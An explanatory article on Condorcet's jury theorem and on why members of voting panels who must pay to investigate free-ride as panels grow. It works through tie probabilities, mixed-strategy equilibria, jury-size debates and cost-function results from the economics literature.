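# Free-riding and biased priors in voting panels whose members must pay to investigate

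## Condorcet's theorem and what it assumes about the voters

Free-riding and biased priors are two reasons why a panel that votes on a question of fact may decide worse than its size would suggest. A member free-rides by leaving others to study the question, saving effort while still sharing the benefit of a correct decision. A prior is the probability a member gives to an answer before seeing any evidence, and some members' priors favour one answer without good reason. Economists have studied both problems with game theory and laboratory experiments, mostly for juries and committees, and the same questions arise for panels of AI graders. The usual benchmark is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which describes voters whose information is independent, unbiased and free.

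In a simple example, three reviewers must accept or reject a piece of work. The state, which they don't know, is whether the work is sound or unsound. Accepting (answer A) is correct if the work is sound, and rejecting (answer B) is correct if it is unsound. If half of all submissions are sound and the reviewers know this, each starts with a prior of 1/2 for A. Each then reads the work and receives a signal, a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability s = 1/2 + q, where q lies between 0 and 1/2 and measures how much better the signal is than a coin toss. Under majority rule, the answer with more than half of the votes wins. The panel's accuracy is the probability that this decision is right.

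Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a right answer that does not depend on how the panel votes. If "sound" meant only "what most reviewers like", the majority would be right by definition, so there would be nothing to prove.

### The theorem

Condorcet's *Essai* runs to 495 pages, and Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, counts it among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Modern authors state the theorem in a compact form. Let the number of members, n, be odd, so that no ties occur. Suppose that the votes are independent of one another given the true answer, and that each vote is right with the same probability s, greater than 1/2. Then:

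1. The panel's accuracy rises as n grows.
2. The accuracy approaches 1 as n grows without limit.

The formula for accuracy adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the votes are right:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · s^k · (1 − s)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of right votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For three reviewers with s = 2/3, all three are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, or 0.741. The probability is 0.667 for a single reviewer and 0.827 for a majority of a panel of seven.

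Accuracy rises because two new members are more likely to correct a panel's wrong decision than to overturn a right one. They can change the decision only if the existing members split by a single vote and both newcomers vote against the majority. When they join a single reviewer, they correct a wrong decision with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 and overturn a right one with probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27. The net gain of 2/27 raises accuracy from 0.667 to 0.741. At every panel size, a correction is s/(1 − s) times as likely as a new error (twice as likely here), so the gain is always positive. It shrinks as the panel grows, to 0.049 from three members to five and 0.037 from five to seven.

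The claim about the limit follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large panel, the share of right votes is almost certain to be close to s, which is above one half. With s = 2/3, a panel of 101 is right more than 999 times in 1,000. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* points out that if s is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a panel of one is best.

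The theorem was almost forgotten after Condorcet's death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), political scientists took notice of it again after Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, and much of the later literature consists of attempts to find premises that real voters might satisfy.

### Independent errors and better-than-even voters

The first assumption is that the voters' errors are independent given the true answer. If we know a submission is sound, learning that one reviewer wrongly voted to reject it doesn't help us predict how the other two will vote. The same is true when a reviewer wrongly votes to accept a submission we know is unsound.

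The words "given the true answer" matter because one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, consider this asymmetry typical. Suppose each reviewer catches unsound work 90% of the time but recognises sound work only 40% of the time. With an even prior, each is right 65% of the time. If we learn that one reviewer was right, the work is more likely to be unsound, and the chance that a second reviewer was right rises to about 75%. Whether one reviewer is right is therefore correlated with whether the other is, even if they have never met. Holding the true answer fixed removes this correlation.

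A secret ballot stops reviewers from copying each other, but their votes can still be correlated because they read the same documents, had the same training, or sat in the same hot room. If all three reviewers rely on one faulty summary of the results, for example, the independence assumption fails and their three votes carry little more information than one.

The second assumption is that every voter is right more often than not, whichever answer is true. The reviewers who recognise sound work only 40% of the time violate it, even though they are right 65% of the time overall. A panel of three such reviewers is right 66.2% of the time, slightly more often than one reviewer alone. A panel of seven is right only 64.4% of the time, and accuracy falls towards 50% as the panel grows further, because a very large panel rejects almost everything. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet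 jury theorem*, Condorcet ruled out such cases by implicitly assuming that each voter is equally likely to make either kind of error. The signal defined above makes the same assumption, since s is the same for sound and unsound work.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that holding fixed everything the reviewers have in common, and not just the true answer, restores independence but undermines the assumption of competence. Among submissions with a misleading summary, the reviewers' remaining errors may well be independent, but each reviewer is wrong more often than right. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that for any given margin, voters are competent by that margin on more questions than they are incompetent by it. Accuracy then still rises with the size of the panel, but it no longer approaches 1.

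Suppose that a reviewer is right with probability 7/9 on four submissions in five and with probability 2/9 on the fifth, which misleads everyone. The reviewer's average accuracy is still 2/3. Yet three such reviewers reach 0.724 instead of 0.741, seven reach 0.771 instead of 0.827, and no panel exceeds 0.8. These numbers are only an illustration, but in general a panel cannot be more accurate than its members' shared evidence allows.

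The theorem also assumes that every voter has the same s. If voters differ, adding members can make the majority less accurate than its best member. For example, if one reviewer who is right 90% of the time joins two who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. According to Urken's summary, Condorcet discussed unequal voters in Part IV of the *Essai*, along with members who influence each other's votes and bad faith.

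### Voting as the evidence points

The third assumption is that members vote sincerely. As Koriyama and Szentes (2009) describe it in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, each member votes as if she were the only voter, for the answer that is best given her own signal. In the theorem as stated above, this means voting for whichever answer her signal favours. A reviewer breaks the assumption if her reading of the work points to rejection but she votes to accept.

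She might have a good reason to do so, and Bayes' rule shows what it could be. The rule tells us how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds, that is, the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

A signal's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting it if A is correct, divided by the probability of getting it if B is correct. When s = 2/3, a signal for A has a ratio of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and a signal for B has a ratio of 1/2. If the reviewer knows that three in four submissions are sound, she begins with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A. A signal for B halves these odds to 3 to 2, which is a probability of 0.6 that the work is sound. Acceptance is therefore still more likely to be correct, even though her signal favours rejection.

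The likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. If the prior is even and each signal doubles the odds of the answer it favours, two signals for A and one for B give odds of 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2 to 1 in favour of A. When signals are equally strong, the pooled evidence always favours the answer with more signals, which is why majority rule suits equally competent voters with an even prior. When the prior is uneven, or one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a majority of signals may not be enough. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021) gives the general condition that the panel should choose an answer when the combined likelihood ratio in its favour is at least as large as a threshold, which depends on the prior odds and the relative harm of the two mistakes.

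A reviewer's best choice also depends on what her colleagues do, so the literature uses the concept of an equilibrium. A strategy is a complete plan of action, such as "vote as the signal indicates". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each member, in which no member can gain by changing only her own. It is symmetric if all members use the same strategy.

Sincere voting passes this test for the three reviewers when the prior is even and the signals are free. Suppose two of them vote as their signals point. The third reviewer is pivotal, meaning her vote changes the decision, only if one colleague accepts and the other rejects. Their signals then cancel out, and her own leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the answer it points to, so she does best to follow it. The same reasoning applies to each of the others.

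An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If all three reviewers vote to accept regardless of what they have read, no single reviewer can change the result by switching her vote, so this is also an equilibrium, and its accuracy is no better than the prior. *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2014) excludes such cases by considering only symmetric equilibria in which members acquire information with positive probability.

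David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that sincere voting is not, in general, an equilibrium. It fails, for example, when voters share a prior that favours one answer strongly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that real voters may not reason strategically, since many could not carry out the calculation and others care about voting honestly. In a large panel, even a slight concern for honesty can be enough to make someone vote sincerely, because a single vote hardly ever changes the decision.

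### Evidence whose quality stays fixed

The fourth assumption is that s, the probability that a reviewer's signal is right, does not depend on the size of the panel or on how long a proper reading takes. It is easy to overlook because the formula contains no symbol for it. The assumption fails when a reviewer skims the work because six other people are reading it.

A small loss of care can cancel the benefit of a larger panel. Seven reviewers with s = 0.6 reach an accuracy of 0.710, below the 0.741 of three reviewers with s = 2/3. The larger panel is more accurate only if its members keep s above roughly 0.616. Adding a few members could also raise competence, by improving the discussion or making members more eager to do well. If competence first rises with panel size and then falls, accuracy may be highest at some finite size, contrary to the theorem's first claim.

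In most real panels, gathering evidence takes effort. Koriyama and Szentes give the examples of a juror, who must pay attention throughout a trial, and a hiring committee, whose members must each read the applications. They add that others cannot easily observe this effort. In the models that follow, a member who investigates pays a private cost, c, to receive a signal before voting, where c is a share of what a correct decision is worth to each member. When c is above zero, a theorem can no longer take s as given, because a member who does not investigate has no signal to vote on, and the incentive to investigate falls as the panel grows.

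Condorcet did not expect large assemblies to meet his theorem's assumptions. Urken reports that throughout the *Essai* Condorcet ranked voter competence above every other structural factor. In a passage that Elbittar and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, Condorcet states the theorem and then remarks that a very numerous assembly cannot consist of very enlightened men. He thought its members would probably be both quite ignorant and quite prejudiced on many subjects.

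Taken by itself, the remark is about the kind of people who fill a large assembly. The game-theoretic work gives a different reason for the same result, which would apply even if every member were able and well-meaning. Members who expect others to investigate have less reason to do so themselves, which explains the ignorance. Elbittar and colleagues suggest that members who know their own vote will rarely matter may let their prejudices sway them.

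## Why each member investigates less as the panel grows

The evidence that a panel member pays to gather benefits everyone, which makes it a public good, and economists expect people to supply too little of such goods. According to *Information Acquisition in Committees*, a 1995 paper by Gersbach was among the first to study committee members' incentives to become informed, and it found that members do not always acquire the amount of information that is best for society under majority rule. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, makes the link to public goods explicit, stating that identical members gather less information than would be best for all of them together. The size of the shortfall depends on how often a single vote decides the outcome.

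### What a signal is worth to the member who pays for it

Take a panel with an odd number of members and an even prior, and consider one reviewer who is deciding whether to read the submission properly. She has n − 1 colleagues, which is an even number. If their votes do not tie, one answer leads by at least two votes and hers cannot change the result, so her signal is worth nothing. If their votes do tie, her vote decides. With a signal she is right with probability 1/2 + q, and without one she can only guess, which makes her right half the time. Reading therefore gains her q in the case of a tie and nothing otherwise:

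private value of investigating = q × probability that the other members' votes tie.

She investigates if this value is greater than c. *Voting with endogenous information acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2017) derives the same condition for panels in which everyone must vote and uninformed members choose at random.

If all her colleagues investigate, each of them is right with probability s, and a tie requires exactly half of them to be right. The probability of this is

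C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × (1/4 − q²)^((n − 1)/2),

where 1/4 − q² is simply s(1 − s), the probability that one given colleague is right and another is wrong. For s = 2/3, q is 1/6 and 1/4 − q² is 2/9. A reviewer with two colleagues faces a tie with probability 2 × 2/9 = 4/9, so her signal is worth 1/6 × 4/9, or 0.074 of the value of a correct decision.

| Members | Probability that the others tie | Value to the member | Value to the whole panel |
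|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.074 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.049 | 0.247 |
| 7 | 0.219 | 0.037 | 0.256 |

The private values for three, five and seven members equal the gains in accuracy from adding two reviewers at a time in Condorcet's theorem. They are equal because a second signal adds nothing by itself. It either agrees with the first or produces a tie that is settled by a coin toss, so the third signal brings the entire gain from one signal to three. Returns diminish in the same way in the theorem, but this does no harm there because signals are free.

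However large the panel already is, each additional pair of members cuts the tie probability by a fraction greater than 4q², which is one ninth here. In a panel of 101, the private value is about 0.00004, so a reviewer who values a correct decision at $1,000 would pay less than four cents to investigate.

The last column of the table is n times the one before it, because all n members benefit equally from the greater accuracy. If a proper reading costs 0.1, a self-interested reviewer on a panel of five will not do it, since it is worth only 0.049 to her. The five members together would gain 0.247, well over twice the cost. As the panel grows, up to seven members, the range of costs at which a member declines work that the panel would want done widens at both ends.

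Better evidence doesn't necessarily encourage members to investigate. A higher q makes breaking a tie more valuable, but it also makes ties less likely. In a panel of five whose members all investigate, the private value peaks at 0.054 when s is about 0.72 and falls to 0.019 when s is 0.9. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2015) calculated how these two effects balance at a cost of 0.08 in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, an earlier version of their paper. With three members, raising s from 0.7 to 1 lowers the predicted share who investigate from 100% to about 82%. With seven members, the same change raises it from zero to about 45%.

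### A worked case with a cost of 0.05

Suppose reading the submission costs each reviewer 0.05 and s is still 2/3. On a panel of three, a reviewer whose two colleagues both read gains 0.074 by reading too, which is more than the cost, so she reads. The only symmetric equilibrium is for all three to read, and the panel's accuracy is then 0.741.

Adding two reviewers makes a panel of five. If the other four all read, the fifth gains 0.0494 from reading, which is less than the cost of 0.05, so it is not an equilibrium for all five to read. It is not an equilibrium for nobody to read either, because a reviewer who read alone would gain 0.167. The only other possible symmetric equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each reviewer reads with the same probability x. The expected gain from reading must then equal its cost, since otherwise each reviewer would either always read or never read.

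To find x, assume that reviewers who have not read the work abstain and that a coin settles ties. A reader's signal then matters only if an even number of her four colleagues have read. If none has, it is worth q. If two have, they cancel out with probability 4/9, and if four have, they tie with probability 8/27. Weighting each case by its probability gives

1/6 × [(1 − x)⁴ + 6x²(1 − x)² × 4/9 + x⁴ × 8/27] = 0.05.

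The equation's only solution between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.38. Adding two reviewers therefore reduces the average number who read the work from three to 1.9. About 9% of the time nobody reads it and the panel decides by coin toss. Another 62% of the time only one or two people read it, and accuracy in those cases is 0.667. Overall accuracy is 0.674, which is lower than on the smaller panel.

Investigation falls from 100% to 38% when the cost exceeds the private value by only 0.0006, because skipping is self-reinforcing. If one of the other four reviewers skips, three are left, and a fourth signal is worth nothing. Even occasional skipping therefore gives the others less reason to read. The decline stops only when skipping is so common that a reviewer has a 14% chance of being the only one to read the work.

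This mechanism depends on uninformed reviewers being able to abstain. The results differ if they must vote and toss a coin to decide how. The table compares the two rules in symmetric equilibrium, with free signals as the benchmark.

| Members | Accuracy with free signals | Uninformed abstain: share investigating | Accuracy | Uninformed toss a coin: share investigating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
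| 3 | 0.741 | 100% | 0.741 | 100% | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.790 | 38% | 0.674 | 97% | 0.784 |
| 7 | 0.827 | 27% | 0.671 | 35% | 0.625 |
| 9 | 0.855 | 21% | 0.670 | 0% | 0.500 |

With compulsory voting, a member who doesn't read the work still votes, by coin toss. This keeps the number of other votes even and ties among them fairly likely, so five reviewers decide better than three. In larger panels, these random votes make decisions much worse, and with nine members a tie is too rare to justify reading the work even if nobody else has read it. Each member investigates less as the panel grows under both rules, but whether five reviewers decide better or worse than three depends on what the uninformed members do.

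### Juries of six and twelve

In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, Mukhopadhaya (2003) applied this reasoning to American juries, arguing that jurors on a larger jury have less incentive to pay attention in court. A larger jury may therefore make worse decisions, even though every juror has pledged to hear the evidence. This challenged judges who had said that juries of six were inferior to juries of twelve, a claim that Condorcet's theorem seems to support.

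The numbers from the worked case give a sense of scale. With free signals, a jury of six is right 79.0% of the time and a jury of twelve 87.8%. At a cost of 0.05, with inattentive jurors abstaining, the figures are 67.2% and 66.8%. The twelve-person jury is worse, but only just. The larger loss is the advantage of almost nine percentage points that the theorem promised and that never appears. (Ties are possible on juries of even size, and a coin settles them here.)

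Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005) questioned two of Mukhopadhaya's assumptions in their reply, *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*. One was that jurors receive nothing if none of them pays attention, as though a jury without information were certain to be wrong. Such a jury could toss a coin and be right half the time. Mukhopadhaya's assumption makes jurors more attentive, because each of them loses more if nobody pays attention. Replacing it with the coin toss strengthens the case for small juries. For s = 0.75 and c = 0.1, Bag and colleagues found that accuracy is highest with three jurors under Mukhopadhaya's assumption. With the coin toss, a single juror was most accurate, and accuracy fell with every juror added, up to the twelve they considered.

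Bag and colleagues' other criticism weakens Mukhopadhaya's result, which assumes the symmetric equilibrium, in which all jurors pay attention with the same probability. They showed that there are also asymmetric equilibria, in which some jurors behave as if they formed a smaller jury and the rest never pay attention. If the jury settles on the most accurate of these, accuracy reaches a maximum at some size and stays there however many jurors join. In the reviewers' case, three of the five read and two abstain. A reader who stopped would save the 0.05 cost of reading but lose 0.074 in accuracy, while an abstainer who started reading would bear that cost for a fourth signal that adds nothing. Accuracy stays at 0.741, as it would with seven or nine reviewers.

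Enlarging the panel neither helps nor harms in these equilibria. In the example with s = 0.75, the most accurate equilibrium after the coin-toss correction is the one in which a single juror pays attention, so eleven of the twelve jurors contribute nothing. Bag and colleagues also found that a single decision-maker gives the largest surplus of benefits over costs, but they counted the benefit of a correct verdict only once while adding up the costs of all the jurors. If each of the n members values a correct decision, the benefit should be counted n times, which would favour more investigation.

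### Agreeing on who investigates

The asymmetric equilibria avoid the loss of accuracy only if members know which of them should investigate, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium all members follow the same strategy. Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, reports Mukhopadhaya's view that assigning these roles may be a severe problem, since jurors are essentially alike and nothing distinguishes those who should listen.

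Jurors' interests may also conflict. In Bag and colleagues' example, no equilibrium is better for every juror than all the others. Inattentive jurors want the equilibrium with the most accurate verdict, while attentive ones prefer to have more jurors share the work, even if the verdict is somewhat less accurate. The five reviewers, by contrast, would all rather have three of them read than leave the reading to chance. With three readers, each reader ends up with 0.741 − 0.05 = 0.691 and each abstainer with 0.741, while in the symmetric equilibrium, where reading is left to chance, each reviewer can expect only 0.654. They might still argue over who gets to abstain.

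A chair could name three readers, or the panel could draw lots or take turns. Differences in effort might also settle who reads, since a reviewer who reads quickly is an obvious candidate. The arrangement would need no enforcement as long as each reader trusted the other two. But if exactly one of the other two has skipped the reading, a reader's own signal is only the second and is worth nothing. If she thinks the chance of this is above roughly one in three, she does better to skip too. Naming the readers may therefore not be enough when nobody can observe who has read the work.

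Even a panel of three reviewers can settle into an equilibrium in which one reads and two abstain, because neither abstainer would gain by reading while the other still abstains. The panel's accuracy is then 0.667, and all three would be better off if they all read.

Strangers who meet once have little opportunity to agree on who will investigate. Bhattacharya and colleagues randomly assigned people to a new anonymous group in every round, partly to prevent them from coordinating on an asymmetric equilibrium, which they doubted people could do under those conditions. They thought that a standing committee, whose members meet repeatedly, might manage it. It therefore seems reasonable to apply the symmetric prediction to panels assembled for a single case, but more cautiously to permanent ones.

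Guha's own model has no deliberation, as in Brazilian juries, where seven jurors vote in secret. Attention costs a juror 0.1 and reveals the truth with certainty, while inattentive jurors vote at random. In the symmetric equilibrium, each member of a three-person jury pays attention 77% of the time, and the jury reaches the right verdict 96% of the time. With fifteen jurors, these figures fall to 8% and 62%. In another equilibrium, a bare majority pays attention and the verdict is always right. If one juror in that majority stops listening, the verdict is wrong only if she and all the other inattentive jurors guess wrong, which is less likely in a larger jury. This equilibrium therefore exists only if the cost of attention is less than 1/2 raised to the power (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of jurors. At a cost of 0.1, that limits it to juries of up to five, so a larger jury might not keep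 to an agreement about who listens, even if it could reach one.

Guha suggests that social norms could guide jurors' expectations when inattentive jurors are wrong more often than right. If inattentive jurors are wrong 80% of the time, for example, a jury of seven has one symmetric equilibrium in which jurors pay attention 70% of the time and another in which they do so only 5% of the time. Which one they reach may depend on whether they expect their colleagues to be diligent. Guha takes the norm as given, so the model cannot explain how a panel with lax habits might develop better ones.

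### Behaviour that resembles free-riding

A reviewer who abstains may be helping her colleagues. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) set out to explain why people abstain even when voting takes no extra effort. In the 1994 Illinois elections, nearly a million people who voted for governor did not vote on a constitutional amendment, although it came first on the ballot.

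In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it turns out to be cheap. At least one voter knows whether it is. The others think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive, so they are inclined to vote for the status quo. If they all do, one of them can be pivotal only when someone else has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters do that, and only when the alternative is better, so an uninformed voter's vote matters only when it is wrong. If all the uninformed voters switched to the alternative, each would have a reason to switch back. They can avoid the problem by abstaining, which leaves the decision to the informed voters. More generally, Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that uninformed voters without a partisan preference who are indifferent between the two candidates do strictly better by abstaining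 than by voting for either.

Nobody in this model free-rides, because voters cannot choose whether to become informed. When panel members can investigate, free-riding happens before the vote, when a reviewer decides not to read the work. Abstaining then reduces the loss of accuracy. If three of five reviewers have read the work and the other two abstain, accuracy is 0.741, compared with 0.685 if those two vote by coin toss. In practice, uninformed people often vote, so real panels may not get the full benefit of abstention.

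A reviewer may also skip the reading to avoid duplicating work. When three colleagues have already read the submission, a fourth signal is worth nothing to her or to the panel. She is free-riding only if the cost c lies between the reading's value to her and its value to the whole panel. The reading is not worth doing if c is above both values, and a self-interested reviewer will do it anyway if c is below both. When signals add value only in pairs, however, the test has to be applied to the pair. A fourth and a fifth reading together would raise accuracy from 0.741 to 0.790, which is worth 0.247 to the five reviewers and would cost 0.10 in total. Neither abstainer can improve accuracy by reading alone, but together they leave out work that is worth more to the panel than it costs.

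Members of larger panels can also be less careful because they have to share a fixed amount of time. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, consider a committee whose salary budget can pay one person for a long investigation or n people for 1/n of the time each. They first assume that competence, the probability of voting correctly, starts at 1/2 and rises in proportion to the time spent. If the whole budget would bring one reviewer to 2/3, three reviewers who divide it reach only 0.556 each, and their majority is right 58% of the time. The three therefore do worse than the single reviewer, even though they all work the hours they are paid for.

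Arrhenius and Markström calculate that, when the budget is small, a group of three does better than a lone investigator only if its members learn more than twice as fast. Members of a group of seven must learn more than three times as fast, and in large groups the required factor grows roughly as the square root of 1.57n. Members might learn faster by pooling their expertise, as a geologist and a railway engineer could when planning a bridge. A group can also do better without learning faster if extra time eventually stops helping. If nobody can get beyond s = 2/3, a large enough budget brings all three reviewers to that limit, and their majority is right with probability 0.741, as before.

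When a fixed budget is divided among members, total effort stays the same as the panel grows, and only each member's share shrinks. When members free-ride, total effort can fall. In the worked case with abstention, the expected number of readings fell from three to 1.9 when two reviewers joined, although all five were free to read. McCannon and Walker (2016), in *Endogenous competence and a limit to the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, find that larger groups also encourage free-riding when members choose how hard to work instead of whether to work. An organiser with a fixed budget can concentrate it on fewer people. If members are free-riding, a larger budget for the panel will not help unless it lowers the cost of investigating or raises what each member gains from it.

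## Whether a larger panel still decides better

When reading costs every reviewer 0.05 and those who have not read abstain, seven reviewers make worse decisions than three. This result assumes that all reviewers face the same cost and either read the work properly or not at all. If some members can investigate at lower cost, or if a little care costs almost nothing, a larger panel may decide better even though each member does less. According to *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), Gerardi and Yariv found in 2008 that the best committee size depends on how much information costs its members and how precise it is.

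### Costs that differ between members

The cost of investigating can differ between members. A reviewer who knows the subject may read the work in an hour, while another needs a day. In the model of Elbittar and colleagues, each member draws a private cost at random and sees it before deciding whether to investigate. F(c) is the probability that a member's cost is at most c. The prior is even, members may abstain, and a coin flip settles ties.

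A member's gain from investigating depends on what her colleagues do, not on her own cost. So if investigating is worthwhile at one cost, it is worthwhile at every lower cost. She therefore has a cost cutoff, c*, below which she investigates and above which she doesn't. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same cutoff, and each colleague investigates with probability F(c*), written as F in the formula below.

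As when everyone faces the same cost, her signal is worth q if an even number of colleagues, 2j, have investigated and their votes tie, and nothing otherwise. The cutoff is the cost that exactly equals the expected gain:

c* = q × Σ C(n − 1, 2j) · F^(2j) · (1 − F)^(n − 1 − 2j) · C(2j, j) · (1/4 − q²)^j,

with j running from 0 to (n − 1)/2. The first three factors inside the sum give the probability that exactly 2j colleagues investigate, and the other two give the probability that their votes tie.

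In Elbittar and colleagues' example, q is again 1/6 and costs are spread uniformly between 0 and 0.1. F is then 10c*, and for a panel of three the equation becomes

c* = 1/6 × [(1 − F)² + F² × 4/9].

The solution is c* = 0.056, so 56% of members investigate. For a panel of seven, the cutoff is 0.039 and 39% investigate, but accuracy rises from 0.665 to 0.706. The table gives solutions of the same equation for other panel sizes. Its last column gives the accuracy if every member's cost is 0.05, the average in the example.

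| Members | Cost cutoff | Share investigating | Average number investigating | Accuracy, costs from 0 to 0.1 | Accuracy, every cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 56% | 1.7 | 0.665 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 45% | 2.2 | 0.689 | 0.674 |
| 7 | 0.039 | 39% | 2.7 | 0.706 | 0.671 |
| 101 | 0.011 | 11% | 11 | 0.87 | 0.665 |

Accuracy rises because a larger panel contains more members with low investigation costs. The cost cutoff for investigating falls as the panel grows, but the number of members below it rises. The chance that nobody investigates drops from 8.7% in a panel of three to 3.3% in a panel of seven. When everyone's cost is 0.05, adding members brings in no one with a lower cost, and the average number who investigate settles at about 1.9. However, three members with differing costs do very slightly worse than one, because a lone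 member always investigates.

This can continue indefinitely only if the lowest possible cost of investigating is zero. Koriyama and Szentes describe a 2007 model by César Martinelli in which voters' costs differ and nobody may abstain. In that model, if the lowest possible cost is above zero, nobody in a large enough electorate investigates.

The improvement in the example also requires uninformed members to abstain. If they vote by coin toss instead, more members investigate (78% in a panel of three and 48% in a panel of seven), but accuracy falls from 0.690 with three members to 0.671 with seven. Elbittar and colleagues find that accuracy also falls as panels grow when half of the members are liable to vote on mistaken hunches.

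### Effort that members can adjust

A reviewer can also skim, read closely or check every calculation. Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003), a draft of an article published in 2006, lets each voter choose x, the amount by which her chance of being right exceeds one half. Her cost is C(x). The marginal cost, C′(x), is the extra cost per unit of added accuracy, and it rises with x.

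If a correct decision is worth 1 to a member, she chooses the x at which the marginal cost equals the probability that the other votes tie. The earlier formula gives this probability, with x in place of q. In a large panel whose members are barely better than chance, it is about 0.8/√n. As n grows, this probability shrinks towards zero, and x also shrinks.

Whether the panel's accuracy suffers depends on how fast x shrinks. On average, the right answer receives nx votes more than half, while chance moves the count by about √n/2 in either direction. The expected lead therefore outgrows the noise if x shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Three cost functions show what can happen:

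- If C(x) = x^1.5, the marginal cost is 1.5√x. Setting it equal to 0.8/√n makes x shrink in proportion to 1/n, which is too fast, and accuracy falls towards one half.
- If C(x) = x², the marginal cost is 2x, so x shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The lead and the noise stay in balance, and accuracy approaches 0.741.
- If C(x) = x³, the marginal cost is 3x², which is tiny when x is small. Voters keep enough accuracy for the lead to outgrow the noise, and the panel's accuracy approaches 1.

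Martinelli's theorem covers cost functions in general. Accuracy approaches 1 if the marginal cost and its rate of increase are both zero at x = 0, that is, if C′(0) = C″(0) = 0. If C′(0) is zero but C″(0) is positive and finite, accuracy approaches a limit between 1/2 and 1. This limit rises with the value of a correct decision. In the x² example, doubling that value raises the limit from 0.741 to 0.837. In all other cases the panel ends up no better than a coin toss.

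With C(x) = x³, each of 101 voters is right 58% of the time, but the majority is right 95% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figures are 53% and 98%. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to inform themselves, so elections fail to reflect what they would want if they were informed. Martinelli's results support Downs's premise about individual voters but show that the conclusion need not follow. They also mean that a narrow vote doesn't indicate a poor decision, since those 1,001 voters are expected to split 53 to 47.

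*The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* gives a simpler condition. Each member makes a noisy measurement and pays for its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise. The precisions of independent measurements add up when members combine their reports, so the panel's accuracy depends only on the total. With an even prior, the value of an extra unit of precision falls steadily towards zero as the total grows. In that case, the total grows without limit as members are added if and only if the first unit of precision has zero marginal cost.

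An example shows why. Suppose precision e costs a member either e²/20 or 0.02e + e²/20. The marginal cost starts at zero with the first function and at 0.02 with the second. Members stop buying precision when its marginal cost equals its value to them.

| Members | Total precision, first unit free | Accuracy | Total precision, first unit costs 0.02 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.685 | 0.8 | 0.673 |
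| 3 | 1.8 | 0.748 | 1.5 | 0.727 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.802 | 2.2 | 0.770 |
| 101 | 9.7 | 0.940 | 4.8 | 0.864 |
| Limit | no limit | 1.000 | 5.8 | 0.886 |

If the first unit of precision is free, the panel's total precision keeps growing as members are added. If the total levelled off, each member's share would shrink towards zero, and so would her marginal cost. More precision would still be worth something to her, so she would buy more. If the first unit costs 0.02, she stops buying once another unit is worth less than that to her, which happens when the total reaches 5.8, however many members share the work. If the cost is simply proportional to precision, the total is the same at every panel size, and adding members only divides it into smaller shares.

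Martinelli's condition looks stricter, since it also requires C″(0) = 0. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* attributes the difference to his use of signals that take only two values. But the paper's own condition still holds when members can report only yes or no, so much of the difference probably comes from the units in which the two models measure effort. For weak signals, precision is proportional to x², so a cost proportional to precision is also proportional to x², which is Martinelli's intermediate case.

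A panel can still fail if only a few members have a low marginal cost for their first bit of effort. In Triossi's (2009) *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?*, voters differ in skill and choose how much effort to make, and everyone must vote. Only the most skilled have zero marginal cost at the start. As the electorate grows, fewer and fewer voters are skilled enough to investigate, and the rest vote without information. The average voter is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the majority's accuracy approaches one half. Triossi shows that limiting the vote to sufficiently skilled people, or raising everyone's skill, can bring accuracy back above one half. When members combine full reports, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* requires only that some fixed share of potential members have zero marginal cost at the start.

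Martinelli thinks it is plausible that a voter's first bit of effort is easy, because voters come across political news all the time and need only give it a little attention. Koriyama and Szentes reply that many kinds of evidence have a fixed cost. A newspaper costs the same even if the buyer never reads it, and a juror must sit through the trial whether or not she listens. They note that a result like Martinelli's no longer holds when there is a fixed cost.

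### A fixed cost and members who pool what they learned

In Koriyama and Szentes's model, every member who investigates pays the same fixed cost and shares her findings. The panel then makes the best decision the combined evidence allows. Up to a certain size, everyone investigates, because one more finding is worth more to each member than it costs her. Beyond that size, either some members never investigate or some choose at random whether to investigate.

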